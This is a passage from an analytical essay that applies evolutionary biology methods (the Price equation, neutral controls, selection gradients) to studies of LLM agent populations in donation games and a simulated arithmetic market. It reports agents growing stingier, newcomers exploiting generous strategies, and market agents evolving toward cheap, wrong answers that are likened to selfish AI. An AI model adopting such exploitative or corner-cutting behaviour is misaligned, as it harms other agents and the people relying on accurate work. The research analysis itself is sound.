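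In the same calculation for the common pool game in groups of four, cooperation falls from 34 to 27 per cent. The change in attitudes alone would have raised it to 36 per cent, but the spread of Gemini more than offset that rise. Here selection spread Gemini's disposition to cooperate less. Welfare was still high because Gemini's programs manage the stock well in small groups, even when all of them are Selfish. The test used four players, so its scores may be a poor guide to behaviour in groups of 64.

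### Why group size mattered

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation through group selection, because some groups of four will by chance consist entirely of Collective users, who then earn a lot. This explanation is incomplete, because Selfish and Collective users in random groups meet the same partners on average, as the unrelated robots did, so lucky groupings alone shouldn't help the Collective attitude. The researchers' own check supports this objection. When users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evens out such luck, the Collective share in the small public goods groups stayed at 40 per cent.

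A better explanation is probably that the programs react to each other. Many Collective programs cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, each player is one of only three that the others respond to, so its cooperation can keep theirs going. In a group of 64, it is one of 63 and hardly affects them. A contributor also loses more in a large group, because it gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

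Reactions to individuals may also help explain why selfishness spread in these large groups but not among the hunter-gatherers. A hunter-gatherer can remember who robbed it, warn others and refuse to hunt with the robber, whereas an anonymous player can punish a defector only by defecting against everyone. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the neglect of offspring.

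### Where the selfish variants came from

In both studies, the experimenters introduced the selfish variants. A type that dies out among the hunter-gatherers cannot return. Random changes can reintroduce the Selfish attitude among the 512 users, but only because the researchers made it one of the two options. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses types chosen by the researchers. It starts with equal shares of three agent types and calculates how the shares would change if types with higher payoffs grew faster. A cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a different type took over in a grid game about collecting coins.

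These designs are good for finding out which dispositions spread under given rules. They can't show how selfish members would arise in a population that has none, because that requires a copying step that can produce new dispositions. Vallinder and Hughes's donation game has such a step, because a language model writes each newcomer's strategy.

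## Generosity across generations in the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran each population on one language model and assigned no agent a selfish type. The model wrote every agent's strategy, so new kinds of greed or generosity could appear in any generation. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all long superseded. Over ten generations, donations tended to rise in the Claude populations and fall in the GPT-4o populations.

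### Rules of the game

Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, the program pairs them at random, and the donor in each pair decides how many units to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between donor and recipient from round to round. Withholding 10 units leaves the donor 10 units better off and the recipient 20 units worse off, so the share an agent withholds measures its selfishness. The study reports the share donated, so a lower number means more selfishness.

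The pairings are meant to prevent agents from repaying each other directly, so an agent can benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Before deciding, a donor sees what share the recipient gave last time, what that recipient's partner had given the time before, and so on for up to three rounds. If donors give less to stingy recipients, agents who give little now will receive less later. This mechanism is called indirect reciprocity.

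After the last round, the six richest agents survive and keep their strategies. Agents that receive in the final round tend to end up richer than those that donate, so the researchers run each game twice, with the final roles reversed the second time, and average the results. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each adapts what it read into its own one-sentence strategy.

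### Rising and falling donations

In the conference version, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) chart the average agent's final resources in five runs per model. These reached several thousand units in the best Claude runs and a few hundred in the best Gemini runs, and stayed below about 40 with GPT-4o. The models differed less in generosity than in final resources, because donations compound. The average agent ends with about 37 units if everyone gives 20 per cent each time, about 390 if everyone gives 50 per cent, and about 5,400 if everyone gives 80 per cent.

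For the best run of each model, the study also reports the average change in donations per generation:

| Model | Change in donations per generation | Generations in which more generous agents tended to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | not stated |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 2 |

The percentages are probably relative to the previous generation's average. If Claude's donations had started at 50 per cent and risen by 4.35 percentage points nine times, they would have reached 89 per cent. Agents that give that much would end with about 12,000 units each, twice the top of the Claude chart. A relative rise of 4.35 per cent each time would take donations from 50 to about 73 per cent and final resources to about 3,000 units, which fits the chart.

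The best run also makes the results look better than they were overall, because Vallinder and Hughes picked it by final resources, which favours runs in which donations happened to rise. Cooperation never rose much in two of the five Claude runs, and it declined in all five GPT-4o runs.

The two failed Claude runs began with average donations of 44 and 47 per cent, and the three successful ones with 50, 53 and 54 per cent. The researchers suspect that a society that starts below some threshold will end in mutual defection. Five runs are only weak evidence for this, since the two failures would have the two lowest starting points by chance one time in ten. But selection can't cause differences in the first generation, and Claude's first generation was more generous than those of the other two models, so part of the gap between the models came from their dispositions. The changes after the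 first generation are harder to explain.

### Selection and transmission with six parents

Every newcomer reads all six survivors' strategies, so it has six parents. The simplest approach is to credit each survivor with a sixth of every newcomer. Each survivor then has two descendants, one from its shares of the six newcomers and one from counting itself. The other agents have none, and the average is one. Relative reproductive success, *w*, is therefore 2 for survivors and 0 for the rest.

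With these values, E(*wz*) is just the survivors' average donation, so the Price equation becomes:

- Selection term = survivors' average − average of all 12 agents
- Transmission term = next generation's average − survivors' average

The average of all 12 agents lies midway between the survivors' average and the non-survivors' average, so the selection term is half the gap between those two averages.

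The transmission term has two sources. Survivors keep their strategies but may give more or less in new company. Newcomers may also give more or less than the survivors they now play alongside, and half of that difference counts, because newcomers are half the population. In two invented populations, the calculation looks like this:

| Average donation | Rising population | Falling population |
|---|---|---|
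| All 12 agents | 50% | 50% |
| Survivors | 54% | 54% |
| Non-survivors | 46% | 46% |
| **Selection term** | **+4** | **+4** |
| Survivors, next generation | 55% | 53% |
| Newcomers, next generation | 59% | 43% |
| All 12, next generation | 57% | 48% |
| **Transmission term** | **+3** | **−6** |
| Total change | +7 | −2 |

In the rising population, the survivors' own change contributes +1 to the transmission term and the newcomers contribute (59 − 55)/2 = +2. In the falling population, the survivors contribute −1 and the newcomers −5. Generous agents were equally likely to survive in both populations, but the falling population became more selfish because its newcomers were stingy.

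A selection term of +4 in one generation could easily be luck. If individual donations had a standard deviation of 10, random selection would typically move the average by about 3 points.

### How far the published results go

For the best run of each model, the study charts the gap between survivors' and non-survivors' donations as a percentage of the generation's average donation. The selection term, as a percentage of the same average, is half this gap. For selection alone to produce Claude's rise of 4.35 per cent per generation, the gap would have had to average 8.7 per cent, with survivors giving more than non-survivors. For GPT-4o's decline, it would have had to average 3.3 per cent, with survivors giving less.

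The written results give the number of generations in which the gap was positive, which is much weaker evidence than the gap's average size. If generous and stingy agents had equal chances at each of the nine handovers between ten generations, generous agents would come out ahead in six or more about 25 per cent of the time, and in two or fewer about 9 per cent of the time. Neither count is convincing evidence of selection. Vallinder and Hughes describe the survival advantage of generous Claude agents as quite weak.

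When donors saw only one round of history instead of three, Claude's rise was less pronounced. This suggests that reputation mattered, but it doesn't show that selection did. When newcomers write their strategies, they know how much history they will see, so a shorter history could also have changed what they wrote.

Crediting the six survivors equally for the newcomers is also an assumption, because newcomers see the scores and may mostly copy the top scorer. Suppose that in the invented populations the top scorer gives 66 per cent, all six newcomers copy it exactly, and the survivors don't change. The next generation then gives 60 per cent on average. With equal credit, selection contributes +4 and transmission +6. If the top scorer gets credit for all six newcomers, selection contributes all +10.

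*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* allows for unequal influence of this kind, but notes that influence is often hard to measure. It is fairly easy to measure with language models, because a researcher can generate a hundred newcomers with one survivor's strategy in the prompt and a hundred without it, then compare their donations.

### Why mutation bias remained possible

Vallinder and Hughes considered three explanations for Claude's rise: generous founders, selection for generous agents, and a mutation bias towards generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the previous generation's survivors, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which is consistent with a mutation bias towards generosity in Claude and away from it in GPT-4o.

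But an agent's donations depend on its partners as well as its strategy. Suppose every agent roughly matches what the recipient last gave, and the six poorest agents, who are removed, were also the stingiest. A newcomer with an exact copy of a survivor's strategy then meets more generous partners than the survivor did before, so it gives more. It looks like a generous mutant even though its strategy is the same. Comparing newcomers with survivors in the same generation removes most of this effect, but the two groups can still meet different partners.

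Another possible explanation for GPT-4o's stingier newcomers is opportunism. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that newcomers have the advantage of moving last. A newcomer that reads six generous strategies can work out that it would do well by giving nothing. Opportunism and a fixed mutation bias both lower the transmission term, but a fixed bias would make newcomers stingier whatever they read, while opportunism would do so only when they read strategies they could exploit.

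The researchers wrote that a rigorous test for mutation bias would require comparing new agents' strategies while holding the background population fixed. They left this for future work.

### Controls that hold lineage fixed

The proposed test can be extended to whole lineages. A researcher can save every strategy from every generation and place each one separately in a group with the same eleven background agents for many games. If descendants give more than their ancestors in these games, the strategies themselves have changed. If they give the same amount, giving rose in the original run because the agents were reacting to the others in their group.

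The test should also hide each agent's age. In the original game, donors see the generation number, and a recipient's name, such as 1_3, shows which generation it first appeared in.

The study prints one randomly chosen strategy per model from generations 1 and 10, which is enough for a rough common test on paper. Claude's first strategy is to open with 40 per cent and then give the average of the three donations in the recipient's history, up to 70 per cent. The later one opens with 62 per cent and then gives a weighted average plus 19 points, up to 89 per cent, with a separate rule for recipients that gave less than 24 per cent. Applying the Claude and GPT-4o strategies to the same three situations gives these donations:

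| Recipient's history | Claude, generation 1 | Claude, generation 10 | GPT-4o, generation 1 | GPT-4o, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 40% | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| Every donation was 20% | 20% | 43% | 10% | 6% |
| Every donation was 60% | 60% | 79% | 30% | 13% |

(These figures ignore some small random and late-round adjustments, and treat GPT-4o's increases and decreases as percentage points from its opening donation.)

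Both models' strategies changed in the same direction as their populations, even in identical situations, so the trends were probably more than reactions to the other agents. However, the evidence comes from only one agent per cell, and the later agents may not descend from the earlier ones.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the researchers' view that Claude's populations developed better ways to punish free-riders. The later Claude strategy gives a stingy recipient more than twice as much as the early strategy did. It gives generous recipients 36 points more than stingy ones, compared with 40 for the early strategy, so the reward for generosity didn't grow. With GPT-4o, that difference shrank from 20 points to 7. If these strategies are typical, later GPT-4o agents had little to gain from a good reputation, which fits the finding that generous agents rarely did better in GPT-4o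 populations.

A common test shows whether strategies changed, but both selection and mutation bias can change them. To isolate the copying step, a researcher can hold the parents fixed:

1. Give the model the same six survivors' strategies a hundred times, and have it write a hundred newcomers.
2. Put the newcomers and the six parents through the common test.
3. Repeat with the strategies of the six agents that didn't survive.

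If newcomers give more than their parents in both cases, the model makes strategies more generous when it rewrites them, regardless of who reproduces. Showing the strategies with and without their scores would reveal whether newcomers are copying the winning strategies.

The starting level of generosity also matters. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies chains in which each model rewrites the previous one's text, and looks for attractors, which are stable forms that different starting texts converge on. If Claude's rewriting has an attractor at 75 per cent, it will raise donations in a population that starts at 50 per cent and lower them in one that starts at 90. Starting chains from stingy, moderate and very generous strategies would show whether such an attractor exists.

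Another control is to freeze the strategies by giving newcomers exact copies of the survivors' strategies instead of having them write their own. Selection and reactions to company continue, but mutation bias can't occur. If donations rise as fast as in ordinary runs, selection and reactions are enough to explain the rise, and the common test can separate those two. The comparison works only for the first few generations, because a frozen population can't produce a strategy more generous than its most generous founder's, and it soon runs out of variation.

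In this experiment, Claude writes the founders' strategies, rewrites them for newcomers, and plays the game. Swapping strategies between base models separates the effects of these jobs. If Claude and GPT-4o each write newcomers' strategies from the same six strategies, and one model plays all of the new ones in the common test, any difference comes from the rewriting. Any difference that appears when both models play the same set of strategies comes from how they carry them out.

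Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution about an unpublished run that mixed GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini agents. It began with four agents of each model and added two of each in every generation. Scores were only slightly higher than with GPT-4o alone and declined a little. Vallinder thinks the GPT-4o agents exploited the others at first, and the others then adjusted their strategies. If so, the Claude and Gemini agents became stingier in response to the agents around them, and selection against generosity would only partly explain the result.

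### Agents that know the survival rule

Vallinder and Hughes told every agent that its goal was to maximize its units after the final round, and that the best-performing half would survive and continue playing. First-generation agents were therefore given the selection rule before any selection had taken place. An agent that withholds units to finish in the top half is following its instructions, so its selfishness is a disposition.

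Knowing the selection rule also affects later generations. A newcomer knows that the six strategies it sees won, and by how much. By reasoning about why they won, it can immediately make an improvement that blind selection would take many generations to find. Such an improvement counts as transmission, even though the agent made it because it knew the selection rule.

The wording of the prompts also changes between generations. Founders have to create a strategy from a description of the game, while newcomers have to modify advice. This change alone could cause a difference between generations 1 and 2.

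Researchers can test the effect of the prompt's wording with little compute by using only the first generation. They can create a few hundred founders with and without the sentence about survival, and with and without the stated goal, then compare their donations. No agent has reproduced at that point, so any difference comes from the wording. Labenz wondered in the interview whether leaving out the goal would change anything. The next step would be to remove both sentences but still select the top half of agents. The simulated market study hides its selection rule from agents in this way.

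Vallinder also tried other changes to the prompt, though not systematically. Explicitly telling GPT-4o agents to cooperate made them more generous, as did giving them all a cooperative personality. Milder hints had surprisingly little effect. None of these changes made GPT-4o's donations rise over the generations. Instructions could therefore raise the level of generosity without producing Claude's upward trend, which makes it less likely that the trend depends only on how generous the founders are.

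In a version of the game with punishment, the effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of its wording. Donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, and the prompt warned that others might do the same to them. Claude's average resources rose somewhat compared with the ordinary game, but its agents used punishment in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. So few punishments could hardly have changed who survived. The warning may have made agents more generous, or the increase may have been due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

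### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the donor game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in advance. Populations of 12 agents then copied successful attitudes exactly until only one attitude was left.

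GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that cooperative dispositions changed between model generations. But in the paper's comparison figures from an earlier study with the same design, the cooperative attitude took over in 53 per cent of GPT-4o runs with the default prompt, the same as for GPT-5.4 Mini. The change in ranking therefore probably has more to do with the game than with the model's age.

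The baseline for drift in this study is the attitude's starting share of the population, because an attitude with no advantage should take over in that fraction of runs. When a third of the agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. This is below the 33 per cent expected from drift, so selection worked against it. When two thirds started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves flipped at random, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, fairly close to the 67 per cent expected from drift.

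Other recent work gives reasons to expect different results from a new donor game, though not all in the same direction. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most model families are moving away from image scoring, which judges donors only by whether they gave, and towards a norm that supports more cooperation. This could matter because, as Hughes said in the interview, Claude 3.5 agents seemed to treat a donor that withheld to punish someone no better than an ordinary free-rider.

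On the other hand, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which lets agents in a donation game gossip about each other, found that stronger reasoners follow their incentives more closely, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. Newer models might therefore start out less generous where reputation is weak. The prompts also describe the agents as self-interested and rational, so part of their disposition comes from the prompts.

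Repeating the original experiment would be cheap. Its 15 runs cost about $86 in total, at $10.21 per run with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini. The programmer CakeCrusher has also published an unofficial version, *cultural_evolution*, that saves every player's parents, strategy, donations and final resources. Those records are enough to calculate both terms for each generation and to rerun the saved strategies in a common test.

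## A simulated market with a no-selection control

Vallinder and Hughes couldn't separate selection from mutation bias because they had no runs in which agents reproduced at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues included such runs in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, where agents answer arithmetic questions for money. From the same starting point, the agents' accuracy rose under one payment rule and fell under another. The random-reproduction runs give some idea of how much of each change came from the copying step.

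### Payment rules that the agents never see

Each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. All agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off and differ only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent gets the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The founders' prompts are 20 rewrites of a two-sentence original, which introduces the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic service and tells it to submit a numeric answer.

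An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. The program then picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites that agent's prompt for a new agent.

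In the accuracy market, an agent has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and one that is always wrong goes bankrupt in round 3. In the token market, an agent breaks even if it uses 100 tokens per answer. One that uses 309, the average in round 1, goes bankrupt in round 5.

Neither the agents nor the rewriting model learns about the payments. The agents also have no memory and get no feedback, so they can't react to a shrinking balance or to their rivals. Present circumstances therefore can't explain any change, a possibility the donor game could not rule out.

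In the neutral runs, there are no payments or bankruptcies. After each round, two random agents leave and two newcomers replace them, with prompts rewritten from those of randomly chosen parents. The researchers ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of questions in all three conditions. Populations therefore face the same question in the last round across conditions, so that round works as a common test.

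### Opposite changes from the same start

The table shows the averages over ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 0.37 | 0.94 | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 0.37 | 0.10 | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 0.38 | 0.67 | 310 | 383 |

The evolved prompts fit these figures. Late prompts in the accuracy market include instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. One in the token market begins "You are a silent calculator," and another includes "Silence is mandatory." The token market was probably still changing at round 25, because an agent that writes 160 tokens per answer still loses 60 units a round.

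Agents in the same run are often relatives, so Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single data point. They compared the first and last rounds with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the runs mostly moved in the same direction. They adjusted the *p*-values because they made 12 comparisons. All four changes in the two markets were significant, with *p*-values of 0.016 to 0.020. In the neutral runs, the rises in accuracy (*p* = 0.117) and token use (*p* = 0.129) were not significant.

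The paper says that some mutation bias can't be ruled out, but the evidence for it is arguably stronger than that. The neutral rise in accuracy was 29 percentage points, which is too large to treat as zero, and its *p*-value was 0.039 before adjusting for 12 comparisons. The test statistics fit accuracy rising in seven or eight runs, falling in one or two and staying the same in one. Drift would have lowered accuracy in about as many runs as it raised it. The adjustment guards against false alarms, but with a control run it is worse to miss a real bias than to suspect one that isn't there.

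Of the 20 founders, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in a neutral run. About two agents were replaced per round in both the token-market and neutral runs, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

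The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, because accurate agents rarely go bankrupt. With so few replacements, random copying would leave about ten founding lineages, so the gap between the market's 5.1 and the neutral figure of 6.7 understates how far the market was from chance. Still, the loss of lineages shows only that some agents reproduced much more than others. Choosing parents from just five agents would have reduced the number of lineages somewhat even if profits had been pure luck.

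### What the neutral runs change

The neutral populations ended at an accuracy of 0.67. The accuracy market ended 0.27 above that level and the token market 0.57 below it, so the token market had about twice the effect of the accuracy market. Measuring the change since round 1 would reverse that comparison, because accuracy rose by 0.57 in the accuracy market and fell by 0.27 in the token market. Accuracy in the token market fell even though rewriting tended to raise it, so selection must have been stronger than the fall alone suggests.

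The neutral runs also determine which changes the researchers can attribute to selection. They compared final rounds with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every run from one condition with every run from the other, giving 100 pairs:

| Comparison with neutral runs | Pairs in which the market run was higher | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market, accuracy | 84 of 100 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy market, token use | 67 of 100 | 0.212 |
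| Token market, accuracy | 4 of 100 | 0.005 |
| Token market, token use | 0 of 100 | 0.002 |

(A tie counts as half a pair.) On this basis, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market. The increase from round 1 was significant, but token use also rose in the neutral runs, and the final difference between the runs with selection and the neutral runs could be due to chance.

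The fall in accuracy in the token market is unusually good evidence that selection can change the behaviour of LLM agents. The founders' disposition can't explain the fall, since the same kind of founders became more accurate elsewhere. Mutation bias seems to have favoured higher accuracy, and drift would not have lowered accuracy so consistently across ten runs.

### Why subtraction is only approximate

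Subtracting the neutral result from a market result would isolate the effect of selection only if rewriting had the same effect in both. It probably didn't, because there was much less rewriting in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs.

A rough correction is possible. Between the first and last rounds, a neutral run replaces 48 agents. If parents and removed agents are typical of the population, each replacement changes the average by one twentieth of the difference between the newcomer and its parent. A total rise of 0.29 then means that each rewrite made an agent about 12 percentage points more accurate (0.29 × 20/48 = 0.12). Applying the same bias to the number of rewrites in each market gives:

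| Market | Rewrites between first and last rounds | Change in accuracy | Expected from rewriting | Left for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18 | +0.57 | +0.11 | +0.46 |
| Token | 48 | −0.27 | +0.29 | −0.56 |

Simple subtraction therefore gives about the right answer for the token market but may seriously understate selection in the accuracy market. The same problem affects the one change that the researchers couldn't attribute to selection, a rise of 131 in the accuracy market's token use. The neutral control's rise of 73 works out to about 30 tokens per rewrite. With only 18 rewrites, the accuracy market should have gained about 27 tokens from rewriting, which leaves about 104 for selection. Selection may well have raised token use there too, and the control may have hidden this effect because it included too much rewriting.

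This correction assumes that every rewrite has the same average effect, which is unlikely. Suppose the rewriting model tends to add "show your working" to prompts that don't mention working, but keeps any existing instruction to stay silent. Accuracy would rise in the neutral runs, but in the token market the rewriting model's bias would disappear once silent prompts had taken over. Subtracting the neutral change would then overstate the effect of selection, because it would correct for a bias that was no longer there.

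Accuracy also cannot exceed 1, so a population at 0.67 can gain at most 0.33 but can lose twice that. Odds are a fairer scale near the limits. The neutral populations ended with odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of a right answer. The accuracy market multiplied these odds by about 8, and the token market divided them by about 18. The token market still had the larger effect, but only by about 40 per cent on a log scale.

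Calculating the transmission term directly within each market would be better. Pilgrim and colleagues published their code, data, transcripts and evolved prompts, so another researcher could give all 1,751 prompts the same hundred questions and compare each newcomer with its parent. That would take about 175,000 answers, nearly 12 times as many as the original experiment, but it would measure mutation bias on the prompts that each market copied.

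### Matching births and deaths

Artificial-life researchers, who study evolution in simulated organisms, faced the problem of mismatched controls decades ago. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) paired each run of a simulated ecology with a parallel run called a "neutral shadow." Whenever a creature was born in the main run, a randomly chosen parent reproduced in the shadow. The shadow also had the same timing of deaths and the same mutation rate, but a creature's traits there had no effect on whether it survived.

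For the market, this would mean giving each run its own shadow. If three agents went bankrupt in round 5 of a token-market run, the shadow would replace three random agents in round 5. The timing matters because bankruptcies can come in bursts. Founders that write about 300 tokens run out of money around the same time, whereas the existing neutral runs replace two agents every round from the start. A shadow of the accuracy market would also have 0.74 replacements per round instead of two.

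*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) used this kind of matching with simulated animals that look for food, fight and mate. It measured the complexity of the animals' neural networks in ten pairs of runs. Over roughly the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster in the runs with selection. But by about step 7,000 it was higher in the runs without selection, and it stayed higher until the end at step 30,000.

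The researchers explain that selection first favoured more complex networks because the founders couldn't sustain their numbers. Once the animals had a workable solution, selection kept it stable, while complexity in the neutral runs kept drifting upwards. Comparing only the early values would have suggested that selection always favoured complexity, and comparing only the final values would have suggested that it always worked against complexity.

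The market's main tests compare the conditions only at round 25. If accuracy in the neutral runs had kept rising to 0.94 by round 100, the accuracy market would no longer have differed from them, even though selection had raised its accuracy much sooner. Comparing the whole curves would show that difference in speed. Matching births and deaths can't remove the other difficulty, because the rewriting model would still start from different prompts in the market and in its shadow.

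### What language models do when they rewrite

Accuracy in the neutral runs may have risen because rewriting by a language model is far from random. In the program-rewriting chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran without selection, the amount of convergence depended heavily on the instruction. For four instructions, they ran 30 chains each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They counted how many different programs each chain visited, and how many different structures, ignoring details such as whether a program turned left or right:

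| Instruction to the model | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (a standard operator replaces random parts) | about 270 | about 143 |

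The standard operator could also return to old programs but rarely did, so the programming language was large enough for continued exploration. Across 50 wordings, the typical chain visited about ten structures. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs (counting the starting one) and 225 structures. This comparison had only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the ranking is tentative. But reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it.

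These results show that a neutral population can't be expected to drift evenly in all directions, as it might if a program changed letters or numbers at random. They don't show that rewriting makes agents greedier, more generous or more accurate, because they concern the form of programs, and programs with the same form can behave differently.

Convergence also depends on how the model selects each word. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly rewritten sentences typically reach a fixed form or a short cycle when the model always selects the most probable next word. When the model samples words with some randomness, the rewrites can keep changing for longer and produce more distinct sentences. The market study used sampling, which may have kept its prompts more varied.

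Researchers can measure convergence as a mutation bias by scoring a trait at the start and end of many chains. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* fits a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. If the line has intercept *I* and slope *s*, with *s* between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on the score *I*/(1 − *s*).

The same method would work for greed in the food example. Suppose prompts whose agents take 8 units lead, after many rewrites, to agents that take 10, and prompts that start at 16 lead to 14. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 6, so both groups are moving toward 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 units. The direction of the bias depends on the starting point, as with the possible attractor in the donor game. The rise from 0.38 in the market's neutral runs is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to prompts that start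 at 0.94.

Among the older models in the telephone study, texts tended to get longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B, and shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B. The pull towards a particular score was stronger when the instruction left more freedom, such as when models continued a text instead of rephrasing it.

Pilgrim and colleagues told their rewriting model that it could add or remove sentences and constraints and change the framing. They chose this broad instruction after a pilot, and a narrower one might have produced a smaller neutral rise. A neutral run therefore applies only to the model, instruction, sampling settings and starting prompts it used, and a researcher who changes any of these needs new neutral runs.

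### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost money

Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that write less are usually less accurate, not because they gained anything from wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplies five-digit numbers much better when it writes out the steps, so a prompt that forbids this saves money but also produces wrong answers.

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral runs, so selection hadn't created it. Deference to hints rose in a similar way in Soubki and colleagues' training experiment, where it tended to occur in rewarded answers.

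The regression that separated greed from speed in the earlier example comes from Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, who introduced it to field biology in 1983. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews what biologists have learned from it. Biologists call its coefficients, here *β*₁ for token use and *β*₂ for accuracy, selection gradients. Each measures direct selection on its trait, with the other trait held fixed. If both traits are measured in standard deviations and their correlation is *r*, the selection term for token use is *β*₁ + *rβ*₂, and for accuracy it is *β*₂ + *rβ*₁. The parts that contain *r* are indirect selection, which acts on a trait only because it is correlated with the other.

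With invented gradients of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two markets would look like this:

| Market | Gradient for tokens | Gradient for accuracy | Selection term for tokens | Selection term for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Accuracy | 0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

In the token market, the selection term for accuracy is four fifths as large as the term for tokens, although accuracy has no effect on an agent's income. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would see strong selection for wrong answers and might look for an advantage in being wrong.

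In 1977, a drought killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. The survivors were heavier than the original population and had deeper, longer beaks. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, the selection gradients showed that greater weight and beak depth were favored, but there was no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because longer beaks also tend to be deeper.

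The researchers in the market study wrote the payment rules, so they already knew which trait affected income. The regression would be more useful for a log of agents in a real market, where the reasons for success are unknown. But with a correlation of 0.82 between traits, the standard errors of the gradients are about 1.7 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated traits, so the researcher needs about three times as much data for the same precision. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* also warns that strong correlations between traits, and unmeasured influences on fitness, can seriously complicate the interpretation.

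Gradients also don't account for unmeasured traits, whereas the covariance between a trait and fitness includes their effects (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014), so it makes sense to report both the gradients and the covariance.

The word "direct" can also mislead. Writing out the steps helps an agent in the accuracy market because it leads to right answers, which avoid fines. But once accuracy is in the regression, the gradient for token use is zero, since extra tokens that don't improve accuracy bring no benefit. Svensson points out that the standard regression treats each trait as if it affected fitness separately, when one may act through another. A zero gradient for token use therefore wouldn't mean that an agent would do just as well if it were forbidden to write out its steps.

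Experiments are the best way to settle such questions. Svensson gives the example of long-tailed widowbirds. Males with longer tails might get more mates because of their tails, or because healthy males have both. In 1982, Malte Andersson changed the males' tail lengths by cutting and gluing feathers, and found that longer tails did increase mating success. In the token market, a researcher could give the agents a calculator that takes only a few tokens to use. If token use still fell but accuracy stayed high, this would confirm that accuracy had fallen in the original market because working cost money, and that the decline depended on what the model could do without it.

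### Are cheap, wrong answers selfish?

Pilgrim and colleagues say that agents with low costs and useless answers resemble the selfish agents Hendrycks describes, although none of them pursues its own interest. Behaviour can count as selfish without that motive, but only if it raises the agent's payoff and harms others.

The first half is clearly true in the token market, since an agent that skips the working keeps more money. The second half is doubtful, because the simulation has no customer who needs the right answer. The market pays 100 units for any answer, and one agent's wrong answers don't reduce what another agent earns. Agents do compete to leave descendants, but this happens in any evolving population, so it can't by itself make a behaviour selfish.

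The broader definition Hendrycks uses, which doesn't always require harm to others, covers the cheap answers. But it also covers careful, correct answers in the accuracy market, where they help agents spread, so it doesn't help much in telling which market made its agents worse.

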